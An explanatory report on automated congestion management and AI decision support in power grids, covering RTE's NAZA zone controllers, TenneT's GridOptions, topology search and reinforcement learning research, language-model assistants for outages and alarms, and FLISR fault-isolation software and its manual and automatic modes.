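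The simulated controller adjusted the farms and ten transformers once a second, and each calculation took less than 40 milliseconds. When the wind rose, it used the transformers to move some power to lines with spare capacity and curtailed only a few of the farms. By the end of the run, the farms were delivering 90.2 percent of the available wind power. With perfect sensitivities they delivered 91.1 percent, so the approximation reduced output only slightly. In a separate comparison at full wind, the farms delivered 50 percent more power under the controller than under a fixed cap of 60 percent.

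The gain on a real grid would probably be smaller. The simulation applied new settings without the 45-second delay and assumed that every farm could report its available wind power and accept any output setting. Some lines also briefly went slightly over their limits.

### Controllers in service

*Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, counts three NAZA controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. CRE set RTE a target of ten more in each of 2025 and 2026 and 15 more in each of 2027 and 2028, which would bring the total to 35 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2028. RTE plans to cover the whole 63- and 90-kilovolt grid between 2030 and 2040.

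Maeght's *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes a controller that RTE planned for three zones with batteries of 10 MW and 20 MWh. It would send orders to the batteries, power plants and switches every five seconds. RTE's grid plan describes the wider NAZA programme only as limiting wind and solar output.

CRE puts the cost of curtailment at about 15 million euros a year. At an assumed payment of 75 euros per MWh, that would be about 200,000 MWh a year. The cost covers RTE's whole policy of building fewer lines, so the zone controllers may account for only part of it. RTE estimates that the policy made room for 18 gigawatts (GW) of extra generation between 2021 and 2024 and saved about 1.8 billion euros of investment. RTE had only 15 controllers by the end of that period, so the controllers alone did not produce these results.

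In some places the controllers may not have enough plants to curtail, because most small solar installations on low-voltage lines lack the equipment to receive curtailment orders. On the grid of Enedis, France's main distribution grid operator, the capacity of these installations grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024. CRE reports that the plants RTE and Enedis can control are no longer sufficient to relieve some local congestion, and criticises both companies for preparing too late. The two companies have begun to pay producers who volunteer to install devices that limit their output.

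### What the control room still does

A zone controller reacts to congestion but does not prepare for it. Maeght assigns preparation to a scheduler above the local controller, which checks whether the zone could withstand the loss of a line and discharges the battery before expected congestion. It also sets how much of the battery other services may use when the lines have spare capacity. In Parisot's description of NAZA, the central layer likewise handles forecasts, preventive action and coordination. The control room has an interface for the controllers, but they issue new orders every few seconds, too often for anyone to review. A person who objects to a controller's orders has to change its targets or take it out of service.

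In older emergency schemes, engineers choose the action in advance, such as "if line A trips, disconnect wind farm B", and the scheme always takes that action. Suppose the wind farm in the earlier example is producing 50 MW. A fixed scheme would disconnect all of it and lower the flow from 112 to 82 MW, although a cut of 20 MW would have been enough. If the farm were producing only 10 MW, disconnecting it would lower the flow only to 106 MW. A zone controller can adjust the cut or add another plant, but a fixed scheme is easier to test.

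A zone controller also needs more communication, and it uses RTE's existing remote-control network to collect measurements and send orders. In *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026) built two platforms that simulate the grid, this network and the controller together. They used the platforms to study communication faults and whether a different design would be more resilient.

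If a curtailment order never arrives, the line in the example stays at 112 MW unless a battery or another plant can help. The line's own protection still disconnects it when the permitted time runs out. Engineers must also decide what a curtailed farm should do if it loses contact. Staying at reduced output may waste energy for hours, but returning to full power may overload the line again.

Neighbouring controllers can interfere with each other even when communication works. Enedis has its own programme, Reflex, which curtails renewable plants to protect its transformers and may act on the same farms as NAZA. CRE told Enedis and RTE to make the systems compatible by 1 January 2026. RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028* (2025) warns that conflicting responses from local controllers could raise costs, and describes a planned system to coordinate them that would be ready for industrial development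 by 2030.

*Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (Belgioioso, Bolognani and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem on a small standard test grid. Separate controllers, each minimising its own area's costs, produced a worse overall result than one central controller. But the central controller placed a heavy burden on some areas, which might refuse to take part. RTE can impose a common plan on its own zones, so refusal is more likely to be a problem at the borders with other grid operators.

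Automatic curtailment also makes the grid's state harder for people to interpret. A line carrying 100 MW may look the same on a screen whether that is its natural flow or a controller is holding back 20 MW of wind power. In the second case, the flow would return to 112 MW if someone switched the controller off. In its roadmap, RTE calls for tools that help control-room operators take the local controllers into account, and warns that operators could make worse decisions if they misread these tools.

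## AI advice in transmission control rooms

RTE's zone controllers curtail wind and solar plants without human approval, but they manage regional lines and choose from a short list of actions. In the control rooms of the main transmission grids, newer software mostly gives advice. Some tools recommend topology actions, and others use language models to read alarms, outage requests and written procedures.

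### Why topology actions are hard to plan

Grid operators usually relieve a congested line through redispatch, paying a power plant on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and a plant on the other side to produce more. Managing congestion cost Germany 3.3 billion euros in 2023 and 2.9 billion in 2024, as Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut report in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). A topology action can sometimes relieve the same line at almost no cost because it uses switches already in the grid.

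Many substations have two busbars, long conductors to which the lines connect, and a switch called a coupler that joins them. Suppose two lines bring 80 MW and 40 MW into a substation, and a northern and a southern line carry the 120 MW away. With the coupler closed, the power divides according to the electrical resistance of the routes beyond the substation, say 90 MW on the northern line and 30 MW on the southern one. If the northern line's limit is 85 MW, it is overloaded. The control-room operator can connect the 80 MW line and the northern line to one busbar and the other two lines to the second, and open the coupler. If the incoming flows stay the same, the northern line now carries 80 MW and the southern one 40 MW.

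This split makes the grid less secure. If the northern line trips, power from the 80 MW line can no longer leave through the southern line and has to take another route around the substation. On a meshed grid, the split also changes the incoming flows, so someone has to recalculate flows across the whole area before operating a switch.

Each line can go on either busbar, so four lines have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Half of these mirror the other half and make no electrical difference. The remaining eight are one with all four lines together, four with a single line on its own, and three with the lines split into pairs. A substation with n connections has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different arrangements, which is 512 for ten connections and more than 500,000 for twenty.

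Nine substations with eight connections each would have about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations. If the grid operator allows at most three to be split at once, about 173 million remain to be checked for every hour of the day and every listed failure. Westerbeck and colleagues count more than 10¹⁹ combinations for a single moment on one real European grid, even with a limit of three substation changes and two disconnected lines.

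Trying one action at a time and keeping the good ones can also miss useful combinations. On that same grid, no single action solved the problem, but some pairs removed most of the overload. Each action in such a pair can make things worse by itself, so a person who tested them separately would reject both.

### TenneT's GridOptions

TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, has built a tool called GridOptions for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where many solar parks want to connect. Control-room operators check the grid for the next day on the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for a result. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the full method:

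1. The software loads TenneT's grid model and its forecasts of supply and demand for the next day.
2. It calculates the line flows for every permitted topology, with all lines in service and after each listed failure. It uses the fast linear approximation, and skips topologies that open more than three couplers, leave a busbar with fewer than two lines, or would let a single failure cut off part of the grid.
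3. It keeps a set of topologies that stay within the limits for as many hours as possible, and makes sure that every hour has several to choose from.
4. It links these topologies into strategies for the whole day. Each strategy is a path through the hours, and each step has a cost based on line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path method finds the cheapest path. The software repeats this with many different weights to produce different trade-offs.
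5. It groups similar strategies and keeps 20 to 30 that use different substations or do best on different goals.
6. It runs these through TenneT's usual simulation program for the full alternating-current check.
7. A dashboard shows the results hour by hour, and the control-room operator compares the strategies and chooses.

A made-up day shows the kind of choice that remains. The percentages are the highest line loading after any single failure.

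| Strategy | Morning | Midday | Evening | Switching operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal topology all day | 95% | 112% | 96% | 0 |
| Split one substation all day | 98% | 93% | 97% | 1 |
| Split it only from midday to evening | 95% | 93% | 96% | 2 |

The normal topology breaks the N-1 criterion at midday. Splitting the substation only when necessary gives the lowest peak, 96 percent, but someone has to switch twice. A control-room operator who knows that the evening shift will be short-staffed may reasonably split the substation in the morning and leave it split.

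TenneT simplified this method for the first deployment. The full search took too long, and staff need to understand a strategy thoroughly before they use it, so new strategies every day would have been too much to learn. The tool instead checks a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast. TenneT's team runs the wider search separately on past days, discusses promising strategies with the control-room operators, and updates the shortlist perhaps once a month.

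Viebahn and colleagues found that simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one case, switching two substations in the morning removed the congestion in several later hours. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that control-room operators often consider, but give no figures. That comparison matters more than the 10 to 20 percent reduction, because experienced operators would rarely leave a congested grid in its normal topology. Without the figures, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction operators would have achieved on their own.

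*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with the tool's entire user group, eight senior control-room operators. All eight completed the 11 tasks, four of them without help. Three of the eight rated the tool's usability, giving it an average of 92 out of 100. Trust averaged 69. No task included poor advice from the tool, so the high scores show that operators could use it, but not that they would catch its mistakes.

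GridOptions sends no commands. People make every decision and carry it out, partly by giving switching instructions over the telephone. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) found the same one-way arrangement in October 2025, in which the software makes recommendations but the control-room operator cannot reply to it.

### A faster search at Elia

Elia Group, which owns transmission grid operators in Belgium and Germany, has less time for the calculation than TenneT. Its planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose topology actions before they arrange redispatch, and those in Belgium try to finish within 30. Westerbeck and colleagues therefore designed their software to finish within 15 minutes, which leaves time for a person to review the proposals.

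The software uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from the normal topology, makes random changes, combines promising results and repeats the process. Graphics processors test thousands of candidates a second with the linear approximation. The main part of a candidate's score is its total overload:

overload = sum over all lines of max(0, highest flow after any listed failure − limit)

If one line would exceed its limit by 30 MW in its worst case and another by 50 MW, the overload is 80 MW.

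The software sorts candidate solutions into 552 groups according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. It compares candidates only within their own group, so it keeps a simple solution even if a complicated one scores slightly better. A search that kept only the best score would tend to favour complicated solutions.

In tests on data from two European grid operators, the best solutions reduced the overload from 1,269 to 160 MW on one grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the other. The 905 MW solution required disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Disconnecting the two lines alone reduced the overload to 918 MW. The 13 MW difference is barely larger than a typical forecast error, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect that control-room operators would prefer the simpler solution.

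These are large reductions, but each test covered a single moment on one past day, and the results vary greatly between moments. The fast approximation also accepts many bad candidates. On the second grid, only 16.9 percent of them passed the full alternating-current check. About a quarter failed because they made the overload worse or overloaded more lines, although the approximation had predicted an improvement. For many others, the simulation found no solution, which can be a sign of voltage collapse.

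A candidate that passes may still be unsafe, because the software does not test short-circuit currents or whether the generators would stay in step after a fault. People do those studies. As of May 2026, planning staff at two European grid operators were evaluating the software and still chose the final topology themselves.

### Reinforcement learning on simulated grids

GridOptions and Elia's software either run a new search each time or choose from a list. Reinforcement learning software instead practises on a simulated grid and learns which actions tend to work in which situations, so it can suggest one almost immediately. Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, and *Learning to Run a Power Network*, the competition series built on it.

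The simulator gives the software the state of the grid, including how heavily each line is loaded. The software changes a substation or does nothing, and the simulator calculates what happens in the next five minutes. As on a real grid, a line that stays overloaded disconnects. The software receives a reward for keeping the grid healthy and adjusts its choices over many thousands of attempts. Researchers usually report the share of time steps the grid survives before a simulated blackout.

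The winner of the 2022 competition adapted AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind had developed for chess, Go and shogi. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines over simulated weeks, while the simulator disconnected lines at random. A neural network proposed actions, and during training a tree search simulated their consequences several steps ahead. The grid allowed 72,958 topology actions, too many to learn, so the researchers kept the 2,000 that a separate search had chosen most often.

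| Method | Time steps survived | Average redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | none |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Neural network's first choice of topology action | 50.4% | none |
| Best of its top 25 choices, after simulation | 65.3% | none |
| Topology actions with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 396 MW |

The combined method needed 60 percent less redispatch and curtailment and kept the grid running for longer. The network's unchecked first choice did much worse than the best of 25 simulated choices, so a large part of the success came from testing the advice before using it. A score of 82.1 percent is good for the competition, but the simulated grid still failed in many of the weeks. Dorfer and colleagues also built a demonstration for control rooms, in which the software ranks several actions and a person tests them and confirms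 one.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, applied a similar method to a much smaller standard test grid, with 14 substations and 20 lines. This grid has 405 possible topology actions, or 203 without mirror-image duplicates. Their best version kept the grid running for 98.43 percent of the time steps, compared with 91.8 percent for a strong rival method and 10.5 percent with no action. The result is not comparable with the 82.1 percent from 2022, because the 118-substation grid used then was far harder.

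Simplicity helped throughout. A reward of 1 for each step the grid kept running, and 0 otherwise, worked better than formulas that also counted costs and safety margins. The software learned fastest when it saw only the line loadings. A tree search without guidance from a trained network performed almost as well as the guided versions and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and suggest that the "intelligence" may lie more in the search and in rules based on physics.

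*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) used the same 14-substation grid and found that the neural network performed better with a compact description of the substations than with more detailed ones. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) adds that control-room operators must be able to audit a recommendation, which is difficult when it comes from a network's learned weights. Real transmission grids have thousands of connection points, so a high score on 14 substations is weak evidence that the method is ready for a control room.

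### What topology tools leave out

NESO, which operates Great Britain's transmission grid, reviewed the tools available worldwide for software that could keep the grid within three kinds of limits: thermal limits, which keep lines from overheating; voltage limits, which protect equipment; and stability limits, which keep generators in step after a fault. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (December 2025) reported that no tool yet handled all three automatically, accurately and at scale.

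NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* draws on interviews with nine grid operators and six vendors. It counts 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that make partial use of such tools. Most use them to plan hours or days ahead, and a support team usually runs the software and passes its advice to the control room.

Thermal limits are the easiest to handle, because the linear approximation is fast and usually accurate enough. NESO puts its error at 1 to 2 percent typically and about 25 percent at worst. The approximation is least reliable when the grid is heavily stressed, which is when control-room operators most need help. It also ignores voltage, which was the problem in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

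The tools also lack a direct connection to SCADA, so vendors often build a separate model of the grid. Checking that this model matches the real grid takes up some of the time the tools were supposed to save.

NESO estimates that considering two or three topology actions together would save it 1 to 3 percent of its balancing costs. It puts the saving at £75 million a year, which is the top of that range. At 1 percent, the saving would be about £25 million, based on balancing costs of £2,506 million in 2023/24. NESO also credits a tool from the vendor NewGrid with saving $100 million at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest. University studies have found that congestion costs could fall by up to half, but with more simultaneous actions than a control room could carry out.

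NESO aims to have a tool for thermal limits across Great Britain by March 2028, if it can agree the funding. Voltage and stability would follow in a programme that runs to 2036. NESO expects fully automating the process to cost £50–100 million.

### Language models for alarms, outages and procedures

A language model is badly suited to calculating power flows, but it can help a person find the right information or use the right program. In *GridMind*, Jin and Kim (2025) describe a system of this kind that they built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A person types a question, language-model agents work out which calculation it needs, and conventional solvers do the arithmetic. On standard test grids, the system gave correct solutions with every language model they tried, and the smaller models were faster than the larger ones and about as accurate.

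Some researchers go further and have the language model propose the action. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a language model learned to imitate a solver that decides which extra lines to open after a safety shutoff has taken others out of service. The model writes its plan as a list that ordinary grid software can check, so it doesn't have to handle the physics itself. However, the plan can only be as reliable as those checks, and the solver uses the same linear approximation as the topology tools.

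Tools closer to use in control rooms have more modest tasks.

#### Outage requests in California

California ISO, the grid operator for most of California, also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Power plants and grid companies send it requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Staff must check that each request is complete and that the combined outages leave the grid secure.

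Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 requests for plant outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. The software company OATI built an assistant called Genie for this work. Khuhro is a senior vice president of OATI, so all the figures on Genie come from its vendor.

Genie has several agents. One reads the next day's requests, compares them with past outages, checks the modelling and the likely effect on the market, and writes a report that marks anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third watches critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. A map also shows staff how much spare generating capacity each area has.

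OATI's main figure is that Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. Finding a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Khuhro does not say how many of the 40 hours remain, or how often Genie misses a dangerous outage or flags a harmless one. Those numbers would matter more than the speed. If staff come to read only the flagged requests, a dangerous outage that Genie misses may go through without human review.

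The engineers on a 2026 conference panel recommended comparing the software with older methods and keeping people in the process. The people who review Genie's recommendations can see the evidence for each one and have the final say. Genie produces reports, answers and alerts, and Khuhro describes no function that switches equipment or approves an outage by itself.

#### Alarms

One fault can set off dozens of alarms. When a line trips, the breakers at both ends report that they have opened, the relays report why, and neighbouring substations may report low voltage or heavy loading. The control-room operator has to recognise that these alarms have the same cause, and spot any that have a different one.

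The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit organisation, has developed aLLarMa, an AI tool that reads alarms together with data on how the equipment is connected. *Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2024) presented it as a concept, and by April 2026 anyone could try it online. EPRI (2026) says that it answers questions in plain English, ranks alarms by importance, and produces summaries and charts for the control room. A person uses these outputs to make a decision, and EPRI's wider plan for control rooms keeps manual authority over switching and dispatch.

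The language model retrieves facts from a graph, which is a database of equipment and its connections. Shah, Kelly and Tang have put the benchmark results from *aLLarMa* online with the raw log behind every number, so outsiders can examine individual mistakes. They ran the tests on hardware as small as a consumer workstation with a single graphics card, so a grid operator could run such a system on its own premises without sending details of its network to an outside company.

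Access to the right data matters because general language models have gaps in their knowledge of the power industry. The American Public Power Association reports that when EPRI tested several models on industry questions, accuracy on the open-ended ones fell below 50 percent in some cases. Newer models may do better, and the test did not cover aLLarMa. EPRI next plans to try assistants in the daily work of electricity companies and measure their accuracy, how much staff trust them, and their effect on operations.

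Engineers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have described more specific failures. Khuhro recounts that language models invented types of grid data and wrote database queries in the wrong language despite instructions. The laboratory's remedy is a strict common vocabulary for grid data, along with conventional programs that recheck any suggested action. The laboratory also warns that out-of-date data can produce a wrong answer even if the model's reasoning is correct.

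#### eGridGPT

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), an American government laboratory now called NLR, began work on a broader assistant named eGridGPT. NREL described it as the first research effort to use generative AI in a grid control room. eGridGPT reads operating procedures, grid data and models, and proposes actions. It tests each action on a digital twin, a computer model that follows the physics of the real grid, before recommending it.

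NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes eGridGPT as a tool to help control-room operators make decisions and interpret data and models. For example, it could find the procedure for an overloaded transformer and test whether the listed action would overload a nearby line. The operator would still give the instruction.

The laboratory has also built SEA-IT, a dashboard that analyses SCADA alarms with a language model running on the premises (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*).

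| Assistant | What it reads | What it produces | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | Nightly reports, cited answers, alerts | Outage reviewers and control-room operators |
| aLLarMa | Alarms, network and operating data | Ranked alarms, answers, summaries | Control-room operators |
| eGridGPT | Procedures, grid data and models | Suggested actions, tested on a digital twin | Control-room operators |

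Of these assistants, Genie has the strongest evidence of regular use, but it does most of its work the night before, when a reviewer can still correct an error. An alarm assistant has to be right during a fault, when many messages arrive at once, and a good average score on ordinary days would be weak evidence that it can do this.

### Whether automation will follow

PJM wants better AI tools but does not want them to run the grid. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," Khan, its chief strategy officer, wrote on 19 October 2026 (*First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Khan added that control-room operators' discretion was more important than ever, and that AI could give them more time and better data.

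Others expect advisory tools to lead to some automation. NESO recommends that grid operators introduce automated support gradually, as trust and familiarity grow. Its outline of a complete topology tool includes automatic execution of the chosen actions as an optional last step. Viebahn and colleagues suggest that a later version of GridOptions might have a "teaming mode", in which the control-room operator would work more closely with the software. A person could still make the final decision in this mode.

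PJM's statement does not rule out a closed loop for one narrow task, and Swissgrid has already moved from advice to closed loop for balancing energy. If Swissgrid's software buys too much energy, the company pays more and can correct the error with another purchase. Topology actions are riskier to automate because a wrong split can overload a line within seconds or leave a town dependent on a single connection.

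TenneT's fixed shortlist would be a plausible place to start automating. Control-room operators have already studied every strategy on it, and the software checks each one against the day's forecast. A closed-loop version could choose only from that list, and only when the full security check found no problem. There is little reason to hurry, however, because the tool runs the evening before, when a person has time to choose. Automation would mainly save labour.

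Speed matters more after an unexpected fault. In the Balkan blackout of 2024, the first two line failures were only about 13 minutes apart. Elia's software, designed for planning, takes nearly 15 minutes to run. Importing the grid data takes about half of that time, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect that much of this could be done in advance. Even then, the control-room operator would have only a few minutes to judge an unfamiliar topology and implement it.

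## Automatic fault isolation in distribution grids

On many distribution grids, software opens and closes switches by itself after a fault, while a person still chooses the topology on transmission grids. The software has far fewer configurations to search than it would on a transmission grid. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to perhaps a few thousand customers, has only a few remote-controlled switches and a few possible connections to neighbouring feeders, so a computer can compare the options in seconds.

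Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software finds the damaged part of a feeder, disconnects it and reconnects the customers on either side. It cannot repair the line, so crews still patrol the damaged section, and people decide when to re-energise it.

### One fault, step by step

A feeder might have three sections in a row, each with 1,000 customers. A breaker in the substation feeds the first section. Switch 1 joins the first section to the middle one, and switch 2 joins the middle one to the last. A tie switch at the far end normally stays open and separates the feeder from a neighbouring one.

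A branch falls on the middle section. Oracle's *Overview* of its FLISR software, which many of the details below come from, describes a sequence like this:

1. The breaker trips within a fraction of a second, and all 3,000 customers lose power.
2. The breaker closes again after a pause, in case the branch has fallen clear. If the fault is still there, it trips again. Two to four attempts are typical, according to Apostolov, in *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*.
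3. After the last attempt, the breaker locks out. FLISR starts its analysis only now, because a temporary fault needs no switching. If the breaker has no lockout signal, the software waits for a set time and then assumes a lockout.
4. The software asks the devices along the feeder for fresh readings. Oracle allows 10 seconds for this by default.
5. The software locates the fault. Each device sets a flag when fault current passes through it. The breaker and switch 1 have set their flags and switch 2 has not, so the fault must lie between the two switches.
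6. The software looks for another supply for the last section and checks that the neighbouring feeder has enough spare capacity. In automatic mode, it has 15 seconds by default to find a solution.
7. It opens switches 1 and 2, which isolates the middle section.
8. It closes the breaker to restore the first section, and the tie to restore the last.

Isolation has to come before restoration. If the tie closed while switch 2 was still closed, the neighbouring feeder would supply the fault and could trip as well.

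When there is only one tie, the capacity check is simple arithmetic. If the last section needs 3 MW and the neighbouring feeder has a limit of 10 MW, the tie can close when the neighbour carries 6 MW, but at 8 MW closing it would overload the neighbour by 1 MW. When several ties could work, Oracle's software generally picks the feeder with the most spare capacity. It also gives priority to feeders from the same substation and those without local generators, according to Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021).

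In *Case Study*, Smith, Dean and colleagues (2024) give a second-by-second log of a simulated fault between two substations on the 46-kilovolt grid of Redstone Arsenal, an army base near Huntsville, Alabama. They work for the base, for Huntsville Utilities, and for SEL, which supplied the software.

| Time since the first trip | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The breaker trips |
| 10 s | The breaker recloses |
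| 12 s | Two devices report fault current |
| 15 s | The breaker trips again and locks out |
| 28 s | FLISR has a plan and starts switching |
| 34 s | The breakers on both sides of the fault open |
| 37 s | The original breaker closes |
| 38 s | The tie closes |

The last customers got their power back 23 seconds after the lockout. Ten of those seconds were a preset delay that let the protection devices finish operating and the data arrive, and switching took another ten. Finding the fault and planning the response took about three. No customers were left without power, because the damaged line only linked two substations. On an ordinary feeder, homes along the damaged section would have had to wait for the repair.

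The log also shows why FLISR has to check which device tripped. The breaker that locked out was not the one nearest the fault, so it had also cut off a healthy substation. The software isolated the damaged line and then closed the breaker again. Once the simulated fault was gone, a return-to-normal command restored the original switch positions in about five seconds, without another interruption.

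None of these steps requires machine learning. Oracle's manual describes fixed rules and power-flow calculations. Alabama Power and Huntsville Utilities use the same kind of method, and their engineers' accounts do not mention machine learning. Other companies may use machine learning, but the systems with the most detailed public records do not.

### What fast switching saves

Grid operators measure outages in customer-minutes, the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes they wait. Suppose the middle section of the example feeder takes 180 minutes to repair, and people need 60 minutes to find the fault and restore the outer two sections by hand:

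1,000 × 180 + 2,000 × 60 = 300,000 customer-minutes

If software restores the outer sections in one minute, the total falls by 39 percent:

1,000 × 180 + 2,000 × 1 = 182,000 customer-minutes

Customers on the damaged section now account for nearly all of the total, and faster software would not shorten their wait. Restoring the others in one second instead of one minute would save fewer than 2,000 customer-minutes. An extra switch halfway along the middle section would save far more, because only 500 customers would then wait for the repair, bringing the total to 500 × 180 + 2,500 × 1 = 92,500 customer-minutes.

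The same arithmetic helps to estimate how much a person's approval adds to the interruption. If the software prepares the plan and a control-room operator approves it within five minutes, the total is 190,000 customer-minutes, only 8,000 more than with full automation. If the operator is busy with other faults and needs an hour, the total returns to 300,000. Automatic switching is therefore most valuable when many feeders fail at once, though storms also create problems for the software.

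### Where the software runs

In a central design, one program in the control centre collects data from all the feeders. It can compare every available route and calculate the load on each, but it depends on long-distance communication and on one set of servers. According to Apostolov, this design usually takes 10 to 60 seconds or more to restore power. Huntsville Utilities chose it because a fast network already linked the utility's substations to SCADA.

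A substation design puts a separate FLISR program in each substation. Smith and colleagues explain that this design is simpler and reacts faster, but that each program covers only part of the grid and may miss a better route through another substation.

In a device-to-device design, the controllers on the feeder can also work out the plan by exchanging messages directly. If switch 1 reports fault current and switch 2 does not, both open, and the tie closes after they confirm that they have opened. Apostolov writes that modern systems restore power this way in under 200 milliseconds. That figure cannot include reclosing time. In the Redstone simulation, 15 seconds passed between the first trip and the lockout, even though the breaker tried to reclose only once. The devices lack data on loads across the wider grid.

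In the oldest approach, the devices exchange no messages. Each one measures only its own voltage and current and follows a timer. On the example feeder, switch 1 is a recloser, a breaker mounted along the line, and it trips and locks out for the fault in the middle section. The tie detects no voltage on the example feeder's side, waits perhaps 30 to 60 seconds for the reclosing attempts to end, and closes. Power then flows through the last section into the fault. Switch 2, also a recloser, detects the current and trips, and the last section stays supplied from the neighbouring feeder.

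This method feeds the fault again for about 100 to 500 milliseconds, which stresses the equipment. It also does not check spare capacity when the fault happens, so engineers must confirm beforehand that the neighbouring feeder can take the load.

| Design | Speed | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 10 to 60 seconds or more | Compares routes across the whole grid | Fails if the servers or long-distance links fail |
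| Substation | Faster than central | Simple, with short links | Covers a limited area |
| Device to device | Under a second once the fault is confirmed | No central point of failure | Needs fast links and does not check loads across the grid |
| Local timers only | Up to about a minute | Works without communication | Briefly feeds the fault again |

Some companies combine these designs. Apostolov describes trials in Ireland in which small computers beside the switches follow local rules if they lose contact with the centre, and accept corrections from it when the link works. The local computers took about 2 milliseconds to run their rules, compared with 200 to more than 1,000 milliseconds for a central program connected over a mobile network. That difference matters little to customers, as the customer-minutes example shows. The greater benefit is that the local rules still work when a storm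 cuts the link.

### The boundary as a software setting

In Oracle's software, a menu determines whether a person has to approve the switching. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* lists four main choices:

| Mode | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Makes no restoration plan | Find the fault, plan and switch |
| Manual | Locates the fault and prepares plans | Review, change and start a plan |
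| Automatic | Locates the fault, chooses a plan and carries it out | Watch, and abort if necessary |
| Restore-only | Can use this feeder to help its neighbours, but does not respond to faults on it | Handle faults on this feeder |

A company can set the mode for the whole grid and for each feeder, and the more restrictive setting applies. If the grid is in automatic mode and one feeder is in manual mode, a person must handle any fault on that feeder. An engineer can therefore keep a hospital feeder or a badly mapped district under manual control while the rest of the grid stays automatic.

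Manual mode is a form of advisory mode. According to Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, the control-room operator can pick a different plan, add safety steps, and then carry out the steps one at a time or have the software run them all. Running them all takes one confirmation, so a hurried operator could approve a long series of switching steps with little more thought than automatic mode requires.

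Automatic mode is a closed loop. Oracle's *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode* explains that a control-room operator can only read the plan while it runs, but can add steps after it ends. The operator can also issue an abort command, which Oracle describes as stopping the process as soon as it can. With the default settings, the analysis lasts at most 25 seconds after the lockout, and switching begins immediately afterwards. An operator who wants to stop it would need to notice the outage, understand the plan and find the command in about that time.

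If Oracle's software takes longer than 15 seconds to find a solution, it keeps the plan but does not carry it out, and a control-room operator can start it. This limit ensures that automatic switching relies on recent measurements, because another device may have tripped by the time a slow calculation finishes.

Alabama Power's software, from GE, offers a similar choice of modes. According to T&D World's *Alabama Power's Distribution System Advancements*, the closed-loop mode uses only automated switches, while advisory mode can recommend any switch on the grid, including ones that a crew must operate by hand. An operator with a crew nearby may therefore restore customers whom the closed-loop mode cannot reach.

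### When the software hands back to people

#### Overloads

In automatic mode, Oracle's software carries out a plan only if it can do so without breaking a limit. When the neighbouring feeder's voltage would be too low or too high, the software can adjust transformers to correct it. When the feeder would carry too much power, the software can look for a way to spread the load over more feeders. If an overload remains, the software switches the event to manual, and a control-room operator has to review the plan.

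An overload can make the outage bigger. In the example, the last section has 1,000 customers. If the neighbouring feeder supplies 3,000 customers and trips because of the extra load, trying to restore power to the 1,000 cuts off 3,000 more. It is therefore safer to err on the side of leaving the last section without power for a while.

The control-room operator also has options that the software lacks, such as asking a factory to use less power, sending a crew to a hand-operated switch, or waiting for demand to fall in the evening. The operator might also accept a small overload for half an hour because the repair is nearly finished. These choices weigh one group of customers against another and depend on facts that may not be in the computer. However, Oracle's settings include one called FLISR_AUTO_EXECUTE_WITH_VIOLATIONS, and the name suggests that a company can allow automatic switching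 even when a limit is violated.

Local batteries and solar panels could make these hand-backs rarer. *Distributed Energy Resource-Cognizant Upgrade Paths to the Traditional Restoration Strategy of Utilities* (Utkarsh, Liu and Ding, 2023) simulated three faults during one day on a model of a real feeder in Georgia. Traditional FLISR ignored local generation and closed a tie only if the healthy feeder could supply the full rated demand of at least the nearest section. Under this method, critical customers went without 7,837 kilowatt-hours. When the software relied on local generation and flexible demand, the shortfall dropped to 2,973 kilowatt-hours. When it planned switching, local generation and demand cuts together, the shortfall was 421 kilowatt-hours.

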